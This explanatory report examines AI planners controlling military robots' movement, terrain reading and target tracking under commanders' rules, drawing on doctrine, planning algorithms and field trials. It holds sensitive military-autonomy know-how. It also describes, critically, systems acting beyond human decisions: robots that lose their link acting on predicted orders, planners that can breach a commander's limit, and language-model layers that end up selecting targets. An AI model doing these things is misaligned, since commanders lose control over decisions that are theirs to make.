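# AI control of the tactical functions of military robots under human-set rules

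## Who decides what: command, control and tactical functions

A military robot is a mobile machine that an armed force uses for work such as carrying supplies, scouting, disposing of bombs or attacking. Some drive, some fly and some swim. By the Second World War, Germany had the Goliath, a small remote-controlled tracked vehicle with an explosive charge inside, and the Soviet Union had the teletank, a tank that its crew steered from a distance. Remote control is still the main military use of robots, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on how soldiers and robots work together. In April 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, claimed that robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months, and that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry.

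A person steering a robot can do little else and needs a steady radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. So designers have been shifting part of the work to the robot. In one such arrangement, people set the mission and its limits and leave the rest to a *planner*, software that turns a mission order into a sequence of actions and revises it as conditions change. The planner handles the *tactical functions*, which are the tasks needed during the mission to carry out the order. The ones at issue are moving, reading the terrain and tracking targets.

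Separating low-level decisions from important ones is harder than it looks, but the case for letting AI control tactical functions under human-set rules depends on it. The argument is that a machine can safely do the low-level work because people keep the decisions that matter. Armies have long worked in a similar way, with junior officers doing the low-level work.

### A patrol to a road junction

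In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an infantry company will move at first light, and its commander wants to know what is using a road junction 4 km ahead. She sends an unarmed ground robot and a camera drone. Her choice roughly follows current American doctrine. Under the March 2025 revision of the US Army's main operations manual, units are to make contact with "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*.

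She orders the two machines to reach the junction by 05:00 and watch it. They must stay inside an area she has drawn on the map, keep at least 200 m from a village, report every vehicle, and pass any request for force to a person. The last condition is relevant even though the robots are unarmed, because the drone may have the best view of the road for miles, and a mortar section that sees its pictures could ask for a strike on something in them.

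The order does not specify the route, the speed, whether the drone should fly ahead, where the robot should stop to get a clear view, or what to do about a fallen tree. The planner decides these things.

### Command and control

Military doctrine gives "command" and "control" separate meanings, though soldiers usually run the two words together. In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the manual on how its officers direct their forces, command is the lawful authority over subordinates that comes with a rank or a post. A commander sets the purpose of an operation, decides what risk is acceptable and answers for the result. Control is the regulation of forces, through directions, reports and adjustments, so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intended. Controlling a robot therefore means directing how it carries out the mission from moment to moment. Hepworth and colleagues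 find much the same split in Australian doctrine, which gives the commander responsibility, authority and accountability and confines control to carrying out orders.

The Army considers command mainly an art and control mainly a science, because control deals with things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, fuel, distances and the time an action takes. This is a fair reason to think control is the part to automate. Planning software can estimate how long a ground robot will take to cover 4 km of wet track, probably better than a tired lieutenant can.

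Two other points in the same manual make the split less clear. First, command does not work without control. A commander who receives no reports has no real authority, which is why the patrol order includes "report every vehicle" alongside the prohibitions. The Army also holds that the commander should decide how much control to keep, and that the right amount changes with the phase of an operation. The landing phase of an air assault needs tight direction from above, and the ground manoeuvre that follows needs much less.

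Commanders remain responsible for how the authority they delegate is used. A lieutenant who receives authority from a captain answers to her for how he uses it, and she still answers to her own superiors for what he did. If a planner takes the lieutenant's place, the captain is still responsible, but nobody can reprimand or court-martial the planner. If the ground robot drives through the village, the company commander has to answer for sending it, perhaps along with the people who built and tested it, but with no subordinate to share the blame.

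### Mission command

*Mission command* is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. It grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan stayed reliable much beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force, so officers on the spot had to make the tactical decisions because they could see what was happening and headquarters could not.

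The Army's manual illustrates the practice with letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant said he would leave the plan of campaign to Sherman, but asked him to send it as early as possible. Sherman answered within days, so Grant saw the plan before the campaign began.

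Command of a robot follows the same pattern. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen describes a process in which a commander orders a task, software helps draw up a plan, and the commander adjusts or approves the plan before it goes to the robot. Moltke's argument also applies, because the ground robot's sensors are at the fallen tree and the company commander is 3 km behind it.

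Hepworth and colleagues test the analogy against each principle of mission command, using ratings from an earlier author, Bunker. The analogy holds for competence but fails for mutual trust, because an officer can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. Shared understanding, orders, the commander's intent (her short statement of the purpose and the result she wants) and disciplined initiative all get a "yes and no", depending on how simple the task is. Hepworth and colleagues think the analogy is good enough to build on, and propose "meaningful human command" as a standard in place of closer supervision.

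The unqualified "yes" for accepting risk looks too generous. The reason given is that machines can quantify risk, but in the Army's account the commander accepts risk on her subordinates' behalf and is answerable if things go badly. Planning software can compute a 5% chance of losing the drone, but a person has to decide whether to take that risk.

Initiative is harder to delegate to a machine. The Prussian system expected officers to adapt to what they saw, "even if their decisions violated previous guidance or directives". A good captain who found the only bridge 150 m from the village might well cross it and explain himself later. The patrol robot may change its route, but it may not waive the 200 m limit, even when doing so would serve the mission. Delegation to a machine therefore keeps mission command's freedom of method but not its freedom to break an order that no longer makes sense.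 This is safer in one respect and worse in another, since a limit that proves mistaken at 04:30 stays in force until a person changes it.

### Captain, officer of the deck, crew

One of the clearest attempts to turn this division into software came from the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. In *The Rational Behavior Software Architecture for Intelligent Ships*, Byrnes, Healey and colleagues (1996) divided the control of an unmanned vehicle into three levels modelled on a ship's company. Their test vehicle was the Phoenix, a robot submarine.

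The *strategic* level corresponds to the captain. It contains the mission as a set of written rules and works through them in order. It stores no map or sensor data, so when it needs a fact, it sends a yes-or-no query to the level below, such as whether the vehicle is ready for launch. It also sends that level commands, such as to select the first waypoint.

The *tactical* level corresponds to the captain's staff. One program acts as the officer of the deck, who runs the ship on the captain's behalf, and it alone exchanges messages with the strategic level. Other programs under it do the work of the navigator, the engineer, the weapons officer and the sonar section. The tactical level stores the world model and breaks each goal into headings, speeds and requests for data.

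The *execution* level corresponds to the crew at the rudder and the engines. It runs calculations at fixed intervals and moves the hardware. As the last safeguard, it also overrides any command from a higher level that would drive the vehicle into an obstacle, and swerves.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) restated the scheme a quarter of a century later with plainer examples. "Left rudder 30 degrees" is execution, searching an area is tactical, and strategic control corresponds to command of the vessel. The paper places most ethical questions at the strategic level, where a constraint can force the system to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. The last condition in the patrol order is such a constraint.

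The patrol fits the scheme. The junction, the deadline and the four limits are strategic. Choosing a track through the wood and following a truck with the camera are tactical. Turning the wheels and keeping the drone level in a gust are execution. However, the comparison with a ship can mislead in three places.

The "captain" is a program. People write its rules before the launch, and it then follows them underwater without being able to consult anyone. The strategic level therefore holds a record of someone's command decisions but does not itself exercise command. Under the Army's manual, command belongs to an individual person, never to an organisation or a headquarters, and a file of rules is even less qualified to hold it.

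The second problem is that the 1996 scheme puts the weapons officer at the tactical level, alongside the navigator. "Tactical" there refers to a position in the chain of orders, not to how grave the task is. An argument that tactical work is safe to delegate because it is tactical would also cover firing a torpedo, not just plotting a course. The case for delegation therefore has to be made separately for each function.

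The upper level also depends on the lower ones. "Keep 200 m from the village" is a strategic rule, but the robot can obey it only if its tactical software has the right position for the robot and the right outline for the village. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot can read its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint. Even if a person alone decides the rule about the village, the robot can still break it because of an error in a function that everyone agreed was minor.

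### Two uses of simulation

Such a system uses simulation at two points, and the word "simulated" can refer to either. One is in the planner, which computes what would probably follow from each of several options and compares the results before it commits to an action. Each computed future is called a *rollout*. If the patrol comes to a flooded track, the planner might run one rollout through the water, one around by the ridge, and one in which the robot waits while the drone takes a look. It then picks the option with the best balance of time and risk.

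Engineers also train and test the whole system in a simulator, a program that stands in for the vehicle and its surroundings, before it runs a real machine. The Naval Postgraduate School did this with the Phoenix because field tests were expensive and the submarine was often unavailable during rebuilding. The upper two levels ran on the same type of computer as the submarine's, and a graphics workstation simulated the vehicle and the sea. The mission was a search and rescue along a figure-eight course. In one run everything worked. In another, the researchers made the power system fail halfway through the outward leg, and the rules for that fault require the submarine to surface and wait for recovery. They then repeated both runs with the top level rewritten in a second programming language and found no statistical difference in speed.

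Byrnes and colleagues wanted to check the logic of the three levels, so they did not build the search itself in any detail. The runs are therefore evidence about the order in which the software made its decisions, but not about whether the Phoenix could find anything. Its top level followed its rules from top to bottom instead of choosing by rollout, and a person could read those rules beforehand. A planner that compares simulated futures can cope with situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but a person cannot read beforehand how it will choose.

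### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under *remote control*, a person steers the machine. Under *automation*, the machine runs a fixed routine whenever preset conditions occur. The meaning of *autonomy* is disputed. NATO uses it for a system that functions without outside intervention, within programmed parameters, towards desired goals, using acquired knowledge and a changing picture of its situation. Schraagen contrasts this with Kaber's much stricter definition, which also requires an autonomous agent to be free to define its own goals. No present weapon meets Kaber's definition, but the patrol meets NATO's because the planner picks its own way to the junction.

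Schraagen's answer is "bounded autonomy", in which people decide what the system should do and under which constraints, and the machine acts within them. The term describes the patrol well, but it is so broad that it covers almost everything. Schraagen places guided missiles and loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find a target) next to each other on one scale, while other writers consider the difference between them crucial.

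His best example of why autonomy and artificial intelligence are separate matters is Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming missiles and contain no AI. Once a person switches them on, they search for, detect, track and fire at anything that fits a profile of speed and angle of approach, within limits that the operators set. They will also shoot down a friendly aircraft if it fits the profile. The patrol's planner is far more sophisticated, but it is much less dangerous because it has no weapons.

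Two more terms describe the person's position. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a person stops it. The sailor who watches the ship's gun and can shut it down is on the loop. The terms are more useful when applied to single functions than to whole machines. The company commander's operator is on the loop for driving because he can halt the ground robot as long as his radio works, but does not approve each turn. A human is in the loop for the use of force.

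### From detection to engagement

Several steps lead from an empty screen to an attack, and the division of labour between humans and AI falls somewhere in the middle. These are the steps for a single truck.

| Step | What happens | In the patrol | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Sensors sweep an area | The drone's camera scans the road | Machine |
| Detection | Software registers that something is there | A warm shape appears at 04:50 | Machine |
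| Tracking | Software keeps a running estimate of where the object is and how it is moving (a *track*) | The shape is heading north at 30 km/h | Machine |
| Target recognition | Software assigns the object to a class | The label reads "truck" | Machine proposes, person judges |
| Target selection | Someone chooses this particular object for attack | The mortar section asks for a strike, and the request goes to an officer | Person |
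| Engagement | Someone uses force against it | The mortar section fires, if the officer agrees | Person |

A robot ordered to report every vehicle has to do some recognition itself, because software that cannot tell a truck from a cow will either report both or miss both. The person can still judge how far to rely on the robot's label.

The distinction between recognizing a target and selecting it is also the most important one legally. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US military classifies its autonomous weapons mainly by the operator's role in target selection and engagement. The ability to drive itself does not put a robot in any of those categories.

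The table leaves out decisions made before the operation begins. Schraagen points out that in drone operations such as those in Afghanistan, choosing targets could occupy hundreds of people for months before any aircraft took off, and he thinks that looking only at the machine's last few seconds misses most of the human control. This is true of planned strikes but much less true of the truck at 04:50, which was in nobody's plan. The officer who receives the mortar section's request has a few minutes at most, and he has only a track and a label to go on, both from the machine.

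## How the planner moves a robot and reads terrain

The company commander's order gives the ground robot a junction, a deadline and four limits, but the robot's wheel motors need a new command every few milliseconds. The planner turns the order into motor commands in layers, each of which breaks an instruction from the layer above into shorter ones for the layer below. People write only the instructions at the top, and software in the lower layers has to estimate how deep a puddle is or what lies behind a crest.

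### Planning in layers

The classic model is 4D/RCS, a reference design for the software of unmanned military vehicles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed it for an Army Research Laboratory programme, and Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) describe it in *4D/RCS*. Its layers follow the structure of an army. The top layers correspond to a battalion, a company, a platoon and a section (a few vehicles working together), and the lower ones to a single vehicle, its driving system, its groups of motors and each motor. Every layer plans about ten steps ahead and replans after roughly a tenth of the time the plan covers. The layer below takes one of those steps as its goal and splits it into about ten smaller ones.

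Here are the lower five layers and the kind of decision each might make on the patrol. Albus and colleagues give the timings as examples.

| Layer | Plans ahead | Replans every | Map range and cell size | On the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section | 10 min | 1 min | 2 km, 30 m | Send the drone ahead to the ridge |
| Vehicle | 1 min | 5 s | 500 m, 4 m | Follow the tree line |
| Driving system | 5 s | 0.5 s | 50 m, 40 cm | Pass left of the fallen tree |
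| Motor groups | 0.5 s | 50 ms | 5 m, 4 cm | Slow down for a rut |
| Single motor | 50 ms | 5 ms | None | Turn this wheel harder |

The arrangement reduces the computing needed. If the maps are square, each map in the three middle layers has about 15,600 cells, whereas a single map with 4 cm cells across the section's whole 2 km would need 2.5 billion.

However, no layer has a map that is both wide and detailed. The driving system can steer round a fallen tree and into a lane that ends at a river, because the river is off its map. In 4D/RCS, the lower layer reacts first, and a problem it cannot fix passes upward until it reaches a layer with a wide enough map to choose another route.

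In this design, the example command for driving to a hill crest includes a position about 50 m away, a speed and heading on arrival, a time limit, and a stealth setting between 1 and 100%. Commands to a section can also include corridor boundaries, a level of aggressiveness and an acceptable risk. The Army's manual treats setting limits and acceptable risk as part of command. Here, someone has to enter them as numbers, because the planner can't use an instruction such as "don't take chances."

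Albus and colleagues expected vehicles to lose radio contact often, so each one carries its own copies of the section, platoon and company layers. When the link fails, the vehicle uses these copies to estimate what its superiors would order, and acts on the estimate. This keeps a robot useful under jamming, but it also shifts decisions from people to the machine without anyone choosing to shift them. For example, the company commander normally decides whether a patrol goes on, but if the radio fails, a program predicts her decision and the robot acts on the prediction. If she wants to keep that decision, she has to state in her order beforehand whether a robot that loses its link should stop, return or carry on.

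*SPIE DCS Digital Forum* (2020) summarises a talk by Stuart Young, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the lessons of the Army's 2001–2008 robotics research. Young said that robots of that generation were brittle and too slow, that they relied heavily on data people had gathered beforehand, and that the work assumed a largely static world. Later robots kept the layered design. The bigger changes since then are in how the driving layers choose an action and read the ground.

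### Planning by rollouts

In 4D/RCS, each layer searches through possible actions, simulates the results and picks the best plan. For driving, one well-tested way of doing this is model predictive path integral control, which Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) set out in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*. It works in a loop:

1. Take the current plan, which is a list of steering and throttle settings for the next few seconds. Make many copies and alter each one at random.
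2. Run each copy through a model of the vehicle. From the present state $x_t$ (position, heading, speed) and a command $v_t$, the model computes the next state, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, v_t)$. The whole chain of states is one rollout.
3. Add up the cost of each rollout, $S = \phi(x_T) + \sum_t c(x_t)$. Here $c$ is the cost of being in a given state, such as on a steep slope, and $\phi$ is the cost of where the rollout ends, such as far from the goal.
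4. Give each rollout a weight that shrinks as its cost grows, and average the commands by weight.
5. Send the first command to the vehicle, and use the rest of the averaged plan as the starting point for the next loop.

The weight of rollout $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-S_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours the cheapest futures. (This leaves out a correction for how the planner drew its samples.) Suppose three rollouts cost 100, 110 and 150. With $\lambda = 10$ they get weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With $\lambda = 1$ the cheapest gets practically everything, and with $\lambda = 100$ the split is a much flatter 40%, 36% and 24%. Williams and colleagues prove that weighting command sequences in this way gives the lowest expected cost that any choice of commands can reach, once the cost includes a penalty for departing from a baseline.

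Averaging can steer the robot toward an obstacle. If half of the good rollouts pass to the left of a tree and half to the right, their average heads for the trunk. New random samples a moment later will usually shift the average to one side, but the risk is a good reason to have a safety filter, a separate program that checks each command before the motors receive it.

The method also accepts penalties that jump suddenly, so a designer can add an enormous one for coming within 200 m of the village. However, the weights on the sampled rollouts always add up to one, so if every rollout crosses that line, the planner still acts on the one with the lowest total penalty. The added penalty therefore strongly discourages the robot from breaking the commander's limit but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

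Williams and colleagues ran the loop 40 times a second on a vehicle one-fifth the size of a car, driving it more than 1,700 laps and 100 km on a dirt track. They wanted to fix a weakness in the systems that won DARPA's driverless-vehicle races in the 2000s. Those systems drew a path first and then used a separate controller to follow it. The path-drawing program accounted for little of how the vehicle slid, so it could draw a path the vehicle could not follow, or rule out one it could.

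The accuracy of a rollout depends on the model $F$ that produces it. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) applied path integral control to hilly courses of 2–3 km. Without a model of wheel slip, the planner predicted that its commanded speed would send the vehicle into the air at a crest. A planner with that error brakes to avoid a jump that would not have happened. Delay also makes the vehicle depart from the rollout. *AlphaTruck* (2026) tested a one-fifth-scale self-driving truck over rough ground at 6–10 m/s, and found that reliability depended on compensating for delay, keeping the computers cool and being able to repair the truck, as well as on the algorithms. At 10 m/s, a command that arrives a tenth of a second late reaches the wheels a metre further on than the rollout assumed.

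These planners can drive aggressively when they have a good model and a good map. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested one on a full-size Polaris MRZR, a light military buggy, with a safety driver on board. The researchers had already loaded a 3D reconstruction of the terrain and its obstacles, so the buggy did not have to sense the ground. Its only sensor was for satellite and inertial positioning. A patrol behind enemy lines will rarely have such a map and must build most of its own on the way.

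### From sensor data to a terrain cost map

Most of the cost $c$ comes from a *terrain cost map*, a grid that gives each patch of ground a number for how hard or risky it is to cross. Several sensors provide the data for the map. According to Army Technology, the vehicles in RACER, an off-road driving programme that DARPA launched in 2021, carry laser scanners, stereo and infrared cameras, radar and inertial sensors.

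A laser scanner times the echoes of its pulses to produce a 3D cloud of points. Software uses the robot's estimated position to place the points on the grid, then calculates the slope, roughness and height of each cell. Cameras add information about the surface, since gravel and mud can have the same shape. A formula or a trained network then converts all this into one number per cell.

Slope is the easy part of reading terrain. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) trains a network towards a target score that falls with slope $s$ along a bell curve, $e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma$ at 0.445 radians. A score of 1 means easy to cross. The score is 0.93 for a 10° slope, 0.50 for 30° and 0.21 for 45°.

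For most other features nobody has a formula, so engineers train models on records of past driving. *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2012) used recordings from DARPA's 2005 desert race to match laser points to the shocks recorded when the vehicle's rear tyres crossed the same spot. Its estimator learned from ten miles of the route and predicted roughness on the next ten. Viswanath and colleagues apply a similar method to overhead data, combining satellite images, aerial laser scans and public maps of 299 areas with 1,130 km of GPS tracks from people who had driven there. They label ground that someone drove over as passable and all other ground as unknown, so that the network doesn't learn to treat open ground as impassable just because nobody drove on it.

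The tracks come from unknown vehicles, so they show only that some vehicle got through. Ground that held a dirt bike may not bear a 12-ton tracked robot. The tracks also record peacetime driving, and the routes people normally use are obvious places for an enemy to lay mines. A cost map learned from the tracks would need a separate layer for enemy threats.

Tall grass, water and ditches cause a large share of the remaining errors. Laser pulses bounce off grass as they would off a bank of earth, so a map made from shape alone shows an obstacle where a vehicle could drive through. In *PIVOT* (2026), a robot with a shape-only map covered only 12.3% of a grassy segment under its own control, and people had to step in three times. When a vision-language model, which relates images to words, helped judge the terrain, the robot covered the whole segment without human help. In woodland, the share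 it covered under its own control rose from 22.7% to 92.6%. Using the model added about 20 minutes over the course.

Recognising grass does not show what is hidden in it. If a robot learns from its camera to ignore the laser whenever it sees grass, it will drive faster towards a boulder hidden there.

Water absorbs laser light and returns a weak echo or none, and a camera records only its surface, so the flooded track on the patrol could be 10 cm or a metre deep and look the same.

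A ditch is hard to detect from a distance because the laser meets it at a shallow angle. From 20 m away, a laser mounted 2 m above the ground strikes the far wall of a 1 m wide ditch only about 10 cm below the rim. From 5 m, it reaches 40 cm down. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h on loose ground may need those 20 m to stop, so the planner has to react while the ditch still looks like a small step. Even when the planner detects the ditch, shape is a poor guide to danger. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* found that a purely geometric method treated all ditches alike, whatever their severity or the vehicle's speed.

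Terrain estimates become less accurate with distance. *RoadRunner* (2024) compared a network that uses three forward-facing cameras with X-Racer, an existing off-road system. Close to the vehicle, X-Racer was practically as good as the reference data, but beyond 25 m the network was better, and its overall mean squared error was about half that of X-Racer. Neither system could assess the ground behind a crest as the vehicle climbed towards it, because no sensor had observed that ground.

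The map also has to record uncertainty. If the flooded patch is equally likely to be 10 cm or 1 m deep, a single average depth for the cell will be wrong in both cases. A more useful map stores the range of possible values, so the planner can slow down or look again where the range is wide. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes this kind of driving. At a crest on a normal country road, the software assumes that the road continues, but it becomes more cautious if it detects a badly parked car and some traffic cones.

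### Two routes past the flood

At 04:20 the patrol reaches the flooded track. Suppose the planner measures everything in minutes, including the loss of the robot (all the numbers here are invented). Going through the water takes 20 minutes, with a 5% chance of getting stuck. A robot stuck there is probably lost, and someone has set the penalty for that at 180 minutes. The ridge takes 32 minutes, with a 1% chance of getting stuck. A crew could free a robot stuck on the ridge's dry ground, and the penalty for that is 90 minutes.

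| Route | Average cost | Average of the worst 1 in 20 outcomes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the water | 28.0 | 180 | 180 |
| Over the ridge | 32.6 | 43.6 | 90 |

The average is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 180 = 28 for the water and 0.99 × 32 + 0.01 × 90 = 32.6 for the ridge. A planner that minimises the average drives into the water, and one that minimises the worst case takes the ridge.

Both are reasonable. Average cost suits an army with forty cheap robots, because it will lose a few and save time on the rest. It suits the company commander less well, who has only one robot. Under a strict worst-case rule, almost any route carries some tiny chance of disaster, so a planner that used only this rule might never move the robot. The middle column is a common compromise, which gives bad outcomes heavy weight without letting the single worst one determine the route.

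To compare routes in this way, the planner must simulate each one several times with different guesses about the ground. Simulations that vary only the steering will not show the risk.

The water's advantage is also easily lost. If the true chance of sticking is 8% instead of 5%, its average rises to 32.8 and the ridge becomes the better route. The ridge is also better if the chance stays at 5% but the commander would value the loss of the robot at 300 minutes. So the choice of route depends on an estimate by the terrain software and on a value judgement that a programmer may have made a year earlier. The commander can delegate the driving and still decide what risk is acceptable, provided the planner lets her see and change the number for a lost robot.

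The planner's third option is to wait five minutes while the drone inspects the water. If the drone could determine whether the water was passable, the average cost would fall to 25.6, lower than for either route, and the average of the worst outcomes would fall to 37.6. The real benefit would be smaller, because the drone's camera cannot see the bottom of brown water either. A planner with only one number per cell would never choose to wait, because its map does not record any uncertainty for the drone to reduce.

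### What field trials have shown

RACER is the largest public test of military off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) describes trials in the Mojave Desert with a fleet of 12 vehicles. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes a later round in Texas that included ditches, creek crossings and night runs. The Texas round is the more convincing test because the research teams had never driven its courses or seen sensor data from them.

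| Trial | Distance | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, Mojave Desert, March 2023 | 396 km in over 55 runs | 16 km/h on average, about 40 km/h at most | Safety operator in a chase vehicle, no count of interventions |
| DARPA, Texas, late 2023 | Over 240 km in over 30 runs | Up to 48 km/h | Nobody on board, no count of interventions |
| *PIVOT*, 2026 | Four segments, one of them 381 m long | 1.6 km/h on the 381 m segment | 3 interventions, against 11 with a shape-only map |
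| Viswanath and colleagues, 2026 | Seven routes at two sites | Not compared | About 85% fewer interventions than with a short-range planner alone |

The patrol would cover its 4 km in 15 minutes at RACER's average desert speed, and in about two and a half hours at the speed of *PIVOT*'s robot. None of these trials shows how far a robot goes at a useful speed before it needs help, which is the figure a commander would most want.

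The papers also define interventions somewhat differently. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* counts an intervention when the safety operator has to stop or steer the robot because of a poor or dangerous decision. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) also counts cases where the robot commits to a route and must double back to reach the goal. *PIVOT* separates help given at impassable ground from help given to a robot that refused ground it could have crossed. The type of failure matters on a patrol because a robot that stops in front of harmless grass loses time and can ask for advice by radio, while one that drives into a ditch may be stuck there permanently.

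Viswanath and colleagues provide good evidence for layering two planners. Their long-range planner uses overhead data to choose a route and passes it to a short-range planner on the vehicle. A robot that sees only its own surroundings can handle nearby terrain well but still drive into dead ends. With both planners, the robot's paths were 5.5% longer than a human driver's. With the short-range planner alone, they were 13.9% longer, and operators had to step in far more often.

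Soldiers began to use the RACER software in 2025. In October, at Fort Hood in Texas, an Army engineer brigade paired the programme's 12-ton tracked vehicle with a rocket-fired explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield. In November, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, who play the enemy in exercises at the National Training Center in California, sent smaller RACER vehicles on long reconnaissance runs. DARPA says that the vehicles crossed complex terrain in the autumn tests without human intervention, and that engineers can now retrain the software for new ground in a day instead of weeks. One sergeant said the system was working very well for his unit's needs.

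This is encouraging, but the account comes from DARPA, which sponsored the programme and was inviting investors to take up the technology. Its announcement gives no distances or failure counts for the Army trials. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes the lane-clearing vehicle as working autonomously, but neither it nor DARPA reports whether a soldier or the software fired the charge. Driving to the edge of the minefield is plainly a tactical function, but launching a line of explosive from there may not be.

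Together, the trials support delegating movement to the planner over open, rough terrain when the worst possible outcome is losing the vehicle. They offer much less support for doing so where people live or where someone is trying to trick the sensors.

### Language models as the upper layer

The upper layers of 4D/RCS assign tasks to vehicles and choose formations. Researchers have begun to use language models in these layers, partly because orders arrive in words and partly because the alternatives have known faults. In *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) argue that hand-written rules become too numerous to manage, and that reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, produces decisions nobody can explain.

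Wang and colleagues' system uses two models. A vision-language model looks at an overhead picture of the whole battlefield and describes each vehicle, which vehicles can see which others, and the situation in each region. A smaller language model reads the description and gives every vehicle a waypoint and an action, such as attack, support, retreat, intercept or lure. Ordinary software then finds a path to the waypoint and drives the vehicle. They trained the models on the output of an expert system with 11 ranked rules. One rule makes a lone survivor retreat if it faces several enemies. Another makes a vehicle attack any enemy that is close and in view.

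The researchers tested their system in a simulated arena of 30 m by 16 m, with five vehicles a side. The vehicles moved at up to 2 m/s and could hit an enemy within 1 m. Wrecked vehicles stayed in place as obstacles. The opponent used either fixed rules or reinforcement learning. The researchers compared their system with one that used rules, one that used reinforcement learning, and one in which a single vision-language model did both jobs.

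The two-model system won 83% of the time against the rule-based opponent and 80% against the learned one. The best of the other systems won 67% and 72%. Without the expert system's training, the two models won only 67% and 71%, so much of their advantage came from the human-written rules they had learned. This supports the method as a way to pass on human tactics but weakens the case that it shows independent tactical skill.

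The margins seem less reliable because each figure is an average over ten experiments, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they counted results. If each experiment was a single fight, the lead over the best rival is only one or two fights, and a win rate of 83% is impossible unless some results count as fractions.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. A decision took about 15 seconds, long enough for a vehicle at top speed to drive the full length of the arena. That is too slow for the 4D/RCS vehicle layer, which replans every 5 seconds, but easily fast enough for the section layer, which replans every minute. It therefore makes sense for a language model to pick the next objective and leave the driving to a rollout planner.

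The descriptions were also unreliable. The vision model's hallucination rate was 21–24%, and it misplaced vehicles that stood close together or behind obstacles. In one example, the error was carried into the orders for two vehicles. The model made these mistakes even with a perfect overhead view, which the patrol will not have. The study was also done entirely in simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the result would hold despite the simulation gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the field. The model also decides far more than movement. An "attack" order specifies a particular enemy, so the same layer that positions the vehicles also selects the targets.

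Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, rejected language models as coordinators for a team of exploration robots for a further reason, that such models depend on a constant connection to outside computers. They instead used a system that matches tasks to each robot's abilities. In a field test that imitated lunar prospecting, one person supervised five robots, and the team finished 82.3% of its tasks although one robot failed completely. Their objection is strong against a large model in a distant data centre, which jamming would cut off, but weaker against the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues used, which are small enough to run on a computer that a vehicle could carry.

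Scout AI, a defence start-up, has made the boldest public claim for the approach. Its chief executive, Colby Adcock, announced a system called Fury with a video, which the blog post *Automating the Kill Chain* describes. In the video, a person gives an order in plain language, and AI agents then direct ground and air robots to find and destroy a target vehicle. Fury's models combine video and other sensor data from the robots into one picture of the battlefield.

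The video shows one case in which an order given in words was divided among different machines and physically carried out. This goes further than Wang and colleagues, who worked only in simulation. But one filmed success cannot show how often the system fails, or how it copes with jamming, decoys or a bystander who walks into view. The blogger takes the trend seriously but thinks Fury has a long way to go before it is much more than a demonstration for investors.

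Even if Fury worked every time, it would be weak evidence for delegating only the low-level functions. The blog gives the order as "find and destroy the red vehicle". A person chose those words, but they could also describe a fire engine, so the software had to work out which object the person meant, as well as follow and attack it.

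## Target tracking and the point where it becomes target selection

At 04:50 the patrol's drone picks up a warm shape on the road north of the junction. Its software must keep following the shape as it passes behind trees, slows for a bend and meets other traffic. Every later step, from recognition to engagement, relies on this track, even though tracking looks like the most harmless of the three tactical functions because following a truck doesn't damage it. An officer who approves a strike on the truck is in practice approving a strike on whatever object the software is following by then.

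### Prediction and correction

Most trackers repeatedly predict where the object will be a moment later, then correct the prediction when a new measurement arrives. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps a *variance* with each estimate, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The square root of the variance is roughly the typical error.

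Suppose a tracker estimates only the truck's distance along the road from a bridge. Its last estimate was 92 m with a variance of 16 (a typical error of 4 m), and the truck was moving at 8 m/s, give or take 3 m/s. The prediction for one second later is 92 + 8 = 100 m. The uncertainty in the speed adds 3² = 9 to the variance, which rises to 25.

The camera then measures the truck at 106 m, with a variance of 9. The filter combines the two:

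$$K = \frac{25}{25 + 9} \approx 0.735$$

$$\hat{x} = 100 + 0.735 \times (106 - 100) \approx 104.4 \text{ m}$$

$$P = (1 - 0.735) \times 25 \approx 6.6$$

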